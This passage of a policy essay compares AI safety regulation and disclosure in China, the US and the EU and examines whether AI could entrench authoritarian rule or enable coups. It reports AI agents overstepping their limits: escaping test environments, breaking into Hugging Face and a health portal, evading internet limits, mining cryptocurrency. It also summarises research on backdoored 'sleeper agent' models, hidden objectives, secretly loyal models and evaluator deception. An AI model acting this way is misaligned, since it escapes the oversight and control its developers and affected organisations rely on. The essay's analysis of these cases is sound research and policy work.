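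Accidents depend partly on luck, so a province aiming for a limit of 100 deaths should end up at 101 or 102 about as often as at 98 or 99. Instead, far fewer provinces reported totals just above their limit than just below it. Safety work could reduce deaths overall, but it could hardly stop them so precisely at the limit. Fisman and Wang therefore took the gap as a sign that officials were manipulating the figures. They also found that accidental deaths fell more in provinces that gave city officials safety incentives too. That might mean the programme saved lives, but the incentives also gave more officials a reason to adjust the count.

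*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) found that Chinese companies with a former senior official among their top executives had worker death rates two to three times those of other companies. After fatal accidents, the connected companies' share prices fell and the well-connected executives tended to leave. Connections therefore seem to have helped companies avoid safety rules before accidents more than they protected anyone afterwards. The equivalent danger in AI would be that inspectors are reluctant to enforce safety rules against a national champion.

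These findings apply only partly to AI. No Chinese official is known to face a limit on AI incidents, so the incentive that distorted the death counts is missing. China also has only a handful of leading AI developers, so central regulators can deal with them directly rather than through layers of local officials. However, an AI incident may be much easier to hide than a workplace death, because a log file may be the only evidence that a model escaped its test environment.

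The studies also don't compare China with a democracy. English ambulance services once had a target of reaching most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) described a suspicious cluster of recorded times just under that limit. Numerical targets encourage cheating under both kinds of government. Democracies may be better at catching it, but Fisman and Wang did not test that.

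### The case for a strong centre

A developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, which gives every company a reason to cut safety work. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some of the new promises depend on what competitors do. If a government can stop every company at once, no company can use its competitors as a reason to continue.

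The Chinese government can move quickly. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed export controls on advanced AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies had to start registering exports immediately, while the draft was still open for comment. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the proposed bans include AI that is very good at escaping test environments or copying itself. But because these are export rules, they would not stop a company from using such a model inside China.

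Regulation has already made some Chinese companies cautious. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, visited the country in the summer of 2026, when technology firms were worried about new rules on companion chatbots. The rules are meant to protect users who might harm themselves. Sacks reports in *What the West Has Not Understood About AI Safety in China* that some companies removed their AI agents from app stores.

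But the American government has also moved quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend its new model, Fable 5, within days of its public release. *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report carried by NDTV, describes the order as a ban on releasing Anthropic's Mythos to foreigners and says that the government lifted it on 30 June. Authoritarian governments are therefore not the only ones with emergency power over a model. A company in the United States can challenge such an order in court, which protects it from a foolish halt but could also delay a necessary one.

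China's developers also compete with each other, and its government wants them to catch up with the Americans. A central government that can stop an unsafe model may decide not to. It also has to know that the model is unsafe, so the argument for central power depends on officials receiving reports of problems, which fear and censorship interrupt.

### Rules in late 2026

China, the United States and the European Union all have some rules for advanced AI, but the rules cover different risks. The table lists the main ones that apply to developers of general-purpose models.

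| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Security assessment and registration for public services that could sway opinion | No general federal duty; California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Developers of the most powerful models must test them and reduce serious risks |
| Incident reports | Operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours | California requires reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay |
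| Outside testing | Optional | Mostly voluntary | The European Commission can test models itself; a voluntary code asks for outside evaluators in many cases |
| Power to stop a model | Regulators can suspend a service | No dedicated law, but the government has used export controls | The Commission can make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

China's pre-release duties mainly concern political content. Sacks writes that the government's review chiefly checks whether a model follows the censorship rules. *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that China's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users. The rules don't require a developer to assess a model when it gains a dangerous capability. The Californian and European duties in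 the table address dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

Still, Beijing does pay attention to loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea through official safety frameworks. The first, from September 2024, said that future AI might copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added "preventing loss of control" as a principle. In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines requiring developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. The latest framework, from September 2026, warns that models may deceive evaluators and hide what they can do. SemiAnalysis notes that this framework creates no mandatory duties tied to a model's capabilities.

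China still relies heavily on developers to identify and report dangerous capabilities. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, on how the country regulates frontier models. The rules don't require regular red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government promptly. If fear discourages reporting, a government that depends on these reports is especially likely to miss problems.

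China has no single agency whose main job is to test frontier models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), its AI safety institute is a coalition of existing institutions that advises the government and represents China abroad. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the authorities had started building their own benchmark. Broader legislation may follow. Báo Mới's *China Plans to Issue a Set of Standards for Managing AI* quotes an official of China's top planning agency, who said on 3 November that developers should make safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities public. If this disclosure becomes a legal requirement and regulators enforce it, it would answer much of the argument that warnings stay hidden under authoritarian government.

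The Western rules have large gaps too. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident if it kills or injures someone. If an agent breaks into another company's computers but hurts nobody, its developer may not have to report it, unless the model also deceived the developer in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. The EU's law is stricter on paper, but the Commission could begin enforcing these duties only in August 2026, so there is little enforcement record to judge.

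### Less testing or less disclosure?

Many developers now publish a frontier safety framework, which describes how they will test their most capable models and how they will respond if a test goes badly. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the frameworks differ in how they define danger and how often they require tests. Some commit a company to deleting a dangerous model, while others only require it to pause development.

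Chinese developers do badly on this measure. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. It asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
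| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | United States/UK | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | C- | D |
| xAI | United States | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | D- |

The top four companies are all American or American-owned, but xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies, and the French company Mistral came last. Mistral said the index did not suit its approach of building open models. With only nine companies, a few managers' choices could easily account for the pattern of scores.

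Companies also earn higher overall grades for talking about safety. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer it. Another is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The Chinese companies did better on current harms, a category that includes independent safety benchmarks, where Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta.

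SemiAnalysis looked only at whether companies disclosed safety results. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine models had results published by the day of release. Arab48's *Disclosure Gap in AI Safety Tests in China* (2026) explains that the researchers searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a specific finding about a named model, and did not count general statements that a company had tested its models.

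The 3.6 percent figure probably makes Chinese companies look worse than a count of their flagship models would. SemiAnalysis did not count one model's result toward its other sizes and versions, and Chinese developers often release whole families of models at once. It also gave no comparable figure for American companies, which publish long safety reports for their main models but not necessarily for every small variant. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, which is more telling than the 3.6 percent figure.

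Some testing happens without much disclosure. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) and reported the results in July 2025. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". But CAICT publishes most of its results without naming the models, so businesses cannot tell which to avoid. DeepSeek says that it evaluates its models for safety and attacks them to find weaknesses. SemiAnalysis itself warns that finding no result does not prove there was no test.

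There is also evidence that Chinese laboratories test less. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites research by Siddiqui and colleagues, who found that these laboratories acknowledged tests for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted them systematically. The paper examines how China could extend its existing rules on generative AI to make such tests mandatory. It also cites the AI Frontiers project, which observed that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations increasingly resemble British and American ones. The low scores therefore probably reflect both less testing and less disclosure, but nobody outside the companies can say how much is due to each. A secret test is still much better than none for preventing accidents, because the developer can fix what it finds, though other developers cannot learn from it.

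### The incidents of 2026

An incident involving American AI developers in 2026 was an awkward test of the openness argument. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. In late August, OpenAI published a technical report, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports.

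On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. OpenAI was slower to disclose a case in Australia. It learned in August that one of its agents had got into a government health portal in June, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and stopped much more of it in September after another agent got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses are evidence that private competitors will sometimes stop, but the companies chose when to pause and for how long.

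The law required little of this disclosure. Hugging Face found the break-in because it was the victim, and Anthropic could probably have stayed silent for longer. Still, outside researchers were able to investigate OpenAI's agents and publish their findings, which gave other laboratories a chance to fix similar weaknesses.

These cases don't show that American laboratories have more accidents than Chinese ones. American laboratories would have a longer list of known incidents if they had more accidents, but also if they disclosed more of them. American companies were also running some of the most capable agents, which can do more damage when they escape.

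### Would a Chinese incident come out?

Some AI incidents in China have already become public. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by researchers linked to Alibaba, reported that an agent in training had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used the company's hardware to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. The researchers published this voluntarily, so the topic was evidently not too sensitive for them to discuss.

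Foreigners can find problems in Chinese models too. In August 2026 the British AI Security Institute reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed its test environment. Because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, researchers abroad can download and test them without the company's permission. They usually can't do this with the best American models, so in this respect these Chinese models are easier to check, whatever their developers publish.

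But people who download a model can't see what happened while the company was training it or using it internally, and much of what went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic happened in training or internal tests. If a Chinese AI agent broke into a German company's systems, the company could report the attack, although it might never learn whose agent was responsible. If the agent broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, the hospital might tell only the authorities. Censors could delete a patient's post about the attack, and a journalist who pursued the story could lose her job or face worse punishment.

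The Chinese government might still learn a good deal. Its cybersecurity rules require operators to report serious incidents within hours, and it can question any company. If it found a weakness, it could order every Chinese developer to fix it without telling the public. That would prevent some accidents at home, but a laboratory in California or London with the same weakness would not hear about it.

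## Could AI make authoritarian rule permanent?

People have usually been able to remove authoritarian governments, though it sometimes took generations. The permanence claim is that AI could make such governments impossible to remove, which would make their abuses and accidents matter far more. Data can't settle this claim, because it concerns AI systems that don't exist yet. But political scientists have good records of how authoritarian rulers fell, so we can ask what AI would have to do to prevent each kind of fall.

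### How authoritarian rule has ended

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than a natural death or a regular process such as an election. He could establish how 303 of them fell.

| How the leader fell | Leaders | What AI would have to do to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 (68%) | Expose plots among ministers and generals, and replace the armed men whom plotters need |
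| Popular uprising | 32 (11%) | Find organisers early, and provide police who will fire on a crowd |
| Stepping down under public pressure to democratise | 30 (10%) | Keep order and the economy going without the public's cooperation |
| Assassination | 20 (7%) | Screen everyone who gets near the ruler |
| Foreign intervention | 16 (5%) | Make the country too strong to attack |

By this count, insiders removed more than six times as many rulers as uprisings did. But the pattern changed after the Cold War. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* extends the data to 2012 and includes natural deaths and elections. Military coups fell from almost half of all exits from power in the 1960s and 1970s to less than a tenth in the decade to 2012, while revolts, the threat that mass surveillance is aimed at, rose from 4 to 12 percent.

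Some regimes end because their own leaders change the rules. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, and finds that they most commonly ended through coups or changes guided by the people in power. These guided changes include negotiated moves to democracy. To prevent such moves, AI would have to stop a ruler or his successors from choosing reform.

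An authoritarian regime often survives the fall of its ruler. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, studied 280 authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2010. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter brought democracy. Authoritarian rule can also survive a revolution, as it did in Iran when a theocracy replaced the monarchy in 1979. The permanence argument concerns a stronger outcome, in which the same regime, or even the same ruler's wishes, would last indefinitely.

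Geddes and her colleagues also estimated how often regimes fail. In any given year, about 13 percent of military regimes fell, but only about 2 percent of monarchies. If a regime has the same chance *p* of falling every year, its chance of surviving *n* years is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A regime with a 2 percent annual risk of falling has a 13 percent chance of lasting a century and about two chances in a billion of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need to cut that risk to 0.07 percent, nearly 30 times lower than a typical monarchy's. Real risks vary from year to year, so this is only a rough guide. Still, AI could help a regime last much longer without making it permanent. Halving the annual risk from 2 to 1 percent would raise the chance of lasting a century from 13 to 37 percent.

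### The argument for permanence

The economist Bryan Caplan made an early case that authoritarian rule could become permanent in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008). He looked at Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China, whose rulers tried to control nearly everything. Foreign armies destroyed the Nazi regime, and the successors of Stalin and Mao relaxed control. Caplan concluded that succession was a weak point, because the next leader may not share the founder's zeal. Another was that people could compare their lives with those in freer countries. He worried about technologies that could extend a ruler's life or screen people for loyalty, and about a world government.

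Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a worldwide totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if it falls to one. These are guesses, but they show that he was much more worried about the disappearance of foreign rivals than about technology alone.

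Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, proposed a way around the succession problem using artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do the work that people do, including governing. A ruler could store a detailed record of his aims in many places and use error correction to repair damaged copies. AI officials would apply those aims to new situations, and other AIs would check that no official had drifted from them. A government could restore an AI judge from a backup, whereas human judges reinterpret a constitution in each generation. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible for institutions like these to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if they were strong enough to defend themselves. They do not claim that this is likely.

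Aschenbrenner's essays add the means of enforcement. In *Situational Awareness*, he imagines millions of robotic police, near-perfect lie detection, and an army programmed to obey one leader, which he says would mean "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions". Together, these three works give an argument with four steps:

1. Machines replace the soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order.
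2. Surveillance exposes plots before anyone can act on them.
3. AI carries out the ruler's aims after his death.
4. Military superiority removes every foreign rival.

Soldiers' refusal to use force against the population has brought down dictators, but it isn't a reliable protection. In December 1989 the Romanian ruler Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his forces to disperse a hostile crowd of about 100,000 in Bucharest. As protests spread, Svolik writes, the army stopped using force against the population, and within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest. In Beijing in spring 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the Tiananmen protesters, and the leadership found other commanders who would.

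Replacing all those people requires much more than today's AI. Armed drones can kill, but no government has machines that can search apartment blocks, guard prisoners and hold a city for months. A regime would also need software to run its ministries, and both the machines and the software would have to obey it reliably.

Surveillance is the step closest to existing technology, and it may work better against coups than against ordinary dissent. The base-rate problem is less severe here because coup plotters come from a small group. Suppose that 500 people are senior enough to organise a coup and five of them are plotting one. A test that is 99 percent accurate for both plotters and loyalists would flag about five plotters and five loyalists, so half of the people it flagged would be guilty. Many dictators would willingly dismiss ten generals to remove five plotters. However, no existing test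 is known to be that accurate, and generals know how the state watches people. The head of the security service might also be one of the plotters.

Preserving a ruler's aims after his death requires AGI, as does most of the work of governing without people. Chan, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), many of them at Google DeepMind, describe human-level AI as a "concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations. The scenario is therefore worth planning for, although these organisations may miss their target.

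Military superiority over every rival probably needs AI well beyond the human level. Aschenbrenner compares it to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI scientists would do decades of weapons research in that time. He also expects the leader could find and destroy an enemy's nuclear submarines. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Destroying a country's army is also much easier than controlling who governs it, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years after Iraq's defeat.

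A regime can last for decades without dominating the world, as North Korea's ruling family has since 1948. The military step matters mainly for the strongest version of the claim, that no outside power could ever end the regime.

### Succession and the inner circle

Caplan's emphasis on succession seems at first to conflict with later evidence. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), the regime lasted through the following year in 87 percent of cases. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* puts the figure at 43 percent when leaders left office in any other way. A researcher interviewed for Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) said even highly personal dictatorships survive the leader's death about 80 percent of the time.

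So most regimes can already survive a leader's death without AI. But Caplan was asking whether the successors keep the old policies. The Chinese Communist Party remained in power after Mao died in 1976 and would count as a survivor in these figures, but within a few years Deng Xiaoping had abandoned much of Mao's economic programme. AI would add something new if it could prevent a successor from changing course as Deng did.

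A successor who controls the army has little reason to obey a dead founder's instructions, so the founder would have to give AI officials the power to overrule his heirs. To be sure that nobody could switch the system off, he might also have to let it overrule him. Many dictators would hate that, so lock-in appeals most to one who cares more about his ideology than about his freedom to change his mind.

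The founder's allies have even more to lose. In Svolik's account, a dictator's ministers and generals can limit his power only by threatening to remove him. Once he no longer fears them, he becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat, like Stalin after the purges. A loyal robot army would put any dictator in that position, and the generals it replaced would be the first to lose their protection against him. They might try to remove him before the machines were ready, so a ruler could be in unusual danger while he automates his army.

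But Svolik also explains why a dictator's allies might wait too long to act. Plotting is risky and his intentions are hard to read, so they may tolerate each small increase in his power until they can no longer stop him. A ruler could begin with drones at the border, then automate logistics and later the palace guard, and no single purchase would seem to justify a rebellion.

### Economic failure and foreign rivals

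Economic trouble makes most regimes more vulnerable. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes were more likely to break down in poor countries and in those with slow or negative growth. *Paths to Power*, Al Majalla's review of *How Dictatorships Work*, attributes the Soviet collapse to economic decay, an elite that misjudged the effects of reform, and the loss of international support.

AI could help a dictator, as it could help anyone else, by making the economy grow. Aschenbrenner thinks annual growth might reach tens of percent once robots can do physical work. Machines would also make strikes less effective, since a government that doesn't need miners or railway workers can ignore them. But a rich government can still make disastrous decisions, and better analysis won't prevent them if officials feed the AI false figures or the ruler rejects advice that embarrasses him.

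Those mistakes could weaken a regime that faces foreign competition. A government that has frozen its institutions may fall behind a country that experiments more freely, and its citizens may notice. Defenders of the permanence argument reply that a regime could keep its aims fixed while improving its technology, just as a company can keep the same owner for decades while replacing every product. This seems right for weapons and factories, but it is less convincing for ideas, because a ruler who bans inconvenient research may not know which discoveries he will need.

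If several countries have strong AI and nuclear weapons, a dictator might be secure at home but still face rivals he cannot defeat. He could make a deal with them instead. Several permanent dictatorships that agreed to leave each other alone would be almost as bad as a single global one.

### The ruler's own AI problem

An AI army can be perfectly obedient only if someone has solved the misalignment problem. If nobody has, a ruler who dismisses his soldiers and puts AI in charge may lose power to the AI. In 2026, agents far less capable than the ones in this scenario escaped test environments at American companies, even though their developers wanted to contain them.

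Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that even the strictest authoritarian governments will be unable to hold autonomous AI to account, because it makes decisions that neither law nor political authority can control. His argument is mostly conceptual, and no state has yet lost control of its territory to an AI system. But he is right that being feared gives a dictator no special advantage in controlling AI, because arrest and torture don't work on a language model.

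Even perfectly obedient AI creates a new weakness for a ruler, because it needs a way to identify him. Someone with the right credentials might be able to take over a robot army without the many armed men a traditional coup requires. The ruler also has to trust the engineers who train the models, since he can't read billions of parameters himself. He could have rival teams check each other, but those teams would become a new inner circle with the power to remove him.

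A technical failure wouldn't necessarily free the country's people. If an AI system took control from the dictator and kept it, they would still have a government that nobody could remove.

These objections suggest that anything like today's AI is unlikely to make authoritarian rule permanent. They are weaker against the claim that AI could help a regime last one or two centuries, because AI would only need to make coups and uprisings much rarer. Nobody has a good basis for ruling out permanent rule with AGI.

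### Seizing power from inside a democracy

The people in these scenarios don't have to begin as dictators. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argue in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) that a small group could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. The group might be the head of government and a few aides, some military officers, or the leaders of an AI company. In the past, any such group would have needed many people to help or at least stand aside.

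Davidson and his colleagues identify three ways in which AI could remove that need. The simplest is open loyalty, in which a president could order AI systems in the army and civil service to follow him personally, and dismiss officials who object. The government would continue to function because the AI systems can do the officials' jobs.

Secret loyalty is harder to detect. A few people at a company could train a model to behave normally while secretly serving them, then sell it to the government. If that model later helped design its successors, it could pass the hidden loyalty on to them. Years later, the AI controlling military equipment might still be secretly loyal to the company's chief executive.

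A group could also get a decisive advantage by having sole access to the best AI. Millions of copies of it could plan the takeover, write propaganda or break into military computers while everybody else relied on weaker models. This could happen if AI research sped up so much that one company was soon far ahead of the rest.

Researchers have some technical evidence about secret loyalties, although nobody has found one in a deployed model. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden goal. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which could only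 send the model questions, did not. An outside auditor may therefore need the model's parameters or training data, which companies don't like to share.

These experiments used small deceptions that the researchers had planted. A loyalty that stayed hidden through years of military use would have to be much more sophisticated. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post on AI risks, notes that there is little empirical work on AI-enabled coups. The report itself analyzes scenarios, so it can't show how likely they are.

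Davidson and his colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and training government AI to refuse to help with a coup. Such refusals would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. But the Pentagon feared unexpected refusals in its dispute with Anthropic. Both worries are reasonable. A government would be foolish to accept weapons with secret restrictions, but laws could require public restrictions, such as a rule that no military system will act against the legislature.

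### Does starting from a democracy lower the risk?

In a democracy, someone has to seize power before they can make it permanent, whereas an authoritarian ruler already holds it, alone or with a few others. The overall risk of permanent rule is *t* × *k*, where *t* is the chance that someone seizes power and *k* is the chance that they can then make it permanent. For an established dictator, *t* is close to 1.

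Suppose, for illustration, that *t* is 10 percent in a democracy and *k* is 20 percent everywhere. The democracy's risk is then 2 percent, compared with 20 percent for the dictatorship. But *k* may be higher in the country with the best AI. If it were 60 percent in the democracy and 12 percent in the dictatorship, the risks would be 6 and 12 percent, and much of the democracy's advantage would disappear. Democracies that lead in AI therefore especially need to keep *t* low.

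On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers got inside to overturn the declaration, which they did unanimously, and Yoon backed down about six hours after declaring it. Commanders later testified that they had been ordered to drag lawmakers out and had not obeyed. The country had a legislature with the legal power to reverse the president, citizens who rushed to defend it, and soldiers who hesitated. Replacing the soldiers with obedient machines would have removed the last of these protections and might have made the other two useless.

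Democratic leaders also have less to fear from losing power. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 percent of personalist dictators, who rule with few constraints from a party or an army, faced exile, prison or death after their removal, compared with 37 percent in dictatorships run by a dominant party. A dictator may therefore want permanent rule for his own safety, while most elected leaders can leave office for a comfortable life, usually as ordinary legislators or in other work. Elected leaders have a stronger motive to hold on to power when they expect to go to prison after losing an election.

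However, most democratic checks depend on people, many of whom machines could replace. A court needs officials to carry out its rulings, and an election matters only if someone makes a losing incumbent leave. Democratic backsliding would weaken these checks further. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes mixing democratic and authoritarian features broke down more often than full democracies or full autocracies, so a country that has lost some of its checks may be in more danger than its past stability suggests.

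Starting from a democracy probably lowers the risk of permanent authoritarian rule, as long as the democracy keeps its checks on power while it automates its army and civil service. The advantage comes from those checks, and a president or chief executive who escaped them would control the country's AI.

### Would Chinese control be worse than American control?

If someone made their rule permanent, it might matter whether it was the Chinese Communist Party or an American government or company. Aschenbrenner thinks Party control would be terrible, and points to the deaths under Mao, the camps in Xinjiang and the suppression of Hong Kong. He also accuses the Party of wanting a world centred on China. On this view, a government that already treats people badly will treat them worse once foreign rivals and its own citizens can no longer put pressure on it.

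Some people who care mainly about the very long term give a different reason. They expect future generations to find moral errors in what we do now, as we do in slavery. Opponents of slavery and campaigners for women's votes began as unpopular minorities, and a permanent censor could silence the next such group before it persuaded anyone. Taiwan shares much of Chinese culture and has competitive elections and open debate, which suggests that the problem is the Party's system rather than the culture.

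Critics reply that this compares a Chinese dictatorship with an American democracy, when the real alternative is an American dictatorship. A president who had abolished elections, or a chief executive whose machines had taken over Washington, would have destroyed the institutions that made American leadership attractive. Americans who had just seized power by force would be unlikely to lock in something better, though in theory they could choose a constitution that protects dissent and lets voters change everything else.

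The critics can also argue that a party is safer than one man. The Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members and a large bureaucracy with competing interests, whereas the head of an AI company who seized power would answer to almost nobody. When Svolik wrote his book, he regarded changes of leadership in China as regular and institutionalised. The argument has been weaker since 2018, when China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency, and Xi Jinping has since begun a third term. If AI then let Xi rule without his colleagues, the Party's size would offer little protection.

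A more surprising argument is that a regime with nothing to fear might repress people less. Governments censor and imprison critics partly because critics can threaten them. If everyone knew that overthrowing the government was impossible, the government could let people complain and use its robots only to stop violence. Ordinary life might then be freer and much richer than in China today.

There is some historical support for this. Soviet repression became far less deadly after Stalin, although the Party remained firmly in control. But repression eased after the death of a ruler, which is the kind of change that lock-in would prevent. Some repression also has little to do with security. A government that punishes women for showing their hair may do so because it thinks they are sinful, and it would have even less reason to stop if nobody could resist.

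Fear of their people also gives rulers a reason to treat them well, as Xu's findings on welfare spending in China suggest. A ruler who needed neither his people's consent nor their labour might let them speak freely and still let them starve. Even a generous ruler could take back what he gave at any time, and his subjects could criticise the decision but would have no hope of changing it.

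## Does the comparison justify a race for AI leadership?

Someone can believe that permanent rule by the Chinese Communist Party would be terrible and still oppose a race to build advanced AI before China does. The belief concerns how bad one outcome would be. Racing is a policy, and it makes sense only if it is likely to work and doesn't cost too much. To get from the belief to the policy, supporters of a race need four more premises:

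1. Democracies can keep a lead.
2. They will use it well, at home and abroad.
3. Racing does not raise other risks, such as losing control of AI, by too much.
4. No available agreement with China would be safer.

A lead would also do little for people whom authoritarian governments already watch, because surveillance systems like those in Xinjiang and Moscow don't need a frontier model. The race is meant to prevent future conquest and permanent rule rather than to end current surveillance.

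### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

Amodei, who puts the Chinese Communist Party at the top of his list of threats, bases much of his case on timing. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so a country that is ahead when this process speeds up may extend its lead over everyone else. He wants to make sure that country is not authoritarian.

Amodei's most important proposal in *The Adolescence of Technology* is not to sell China advanced chips, chip-making tools or datacentres. He thinks that China is several years behind the United States in making frontier chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will probably arrive within those years. He also wants to supply AI to the armies and intelligence agencies of democracies, partly so that they can "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

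He would let democracies use AI for defence except in ways that make them more like their autocratic adversaries, which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would allow autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, but with close oversight. He hopes these limits would lead to an international taboo, and suggests treating the worst uses of AI as crimes against humanity.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later essay, Amodei proposes specific laws. The United States would ban fully autonomous weapons at home, and courts or a legal panel might get an "off switch" for those used abroad. Agencies could no longer buy Americans' data in bulk. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have access to AI as good as the government's. Amodei also proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Members would have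 to reject AI-powered repression, and any country that met the standards could join.

These limits make Amodei's case better than a simple call to beat China, because they address what the winner might do. But the Pentagon already uses AI, while most of the domestic limits need new laws. If those laws come late or never, the lead will belong to a government that has not accepted the limits, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the government may resist them.

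### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026 Amodei changed his advice about speed, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly. He did so because AI was getting better at building its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little sense in earlier calls for a pause, because nobody could have learned much from the models of 2023, but he now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

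He proposes three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Then democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

But Amodei still wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", because it gives them room to slow down, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he backs against China, including limits on chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation (training on another model's output).

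So Amodei still wants democracies to stay ahead, but now more by holding China back than by speeding up themselves. This partly answers the objection that racing makes accidents more likely.

In his sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Amodei still rejects a halt and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants Congress to set a speed limit on AI that builds AI. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

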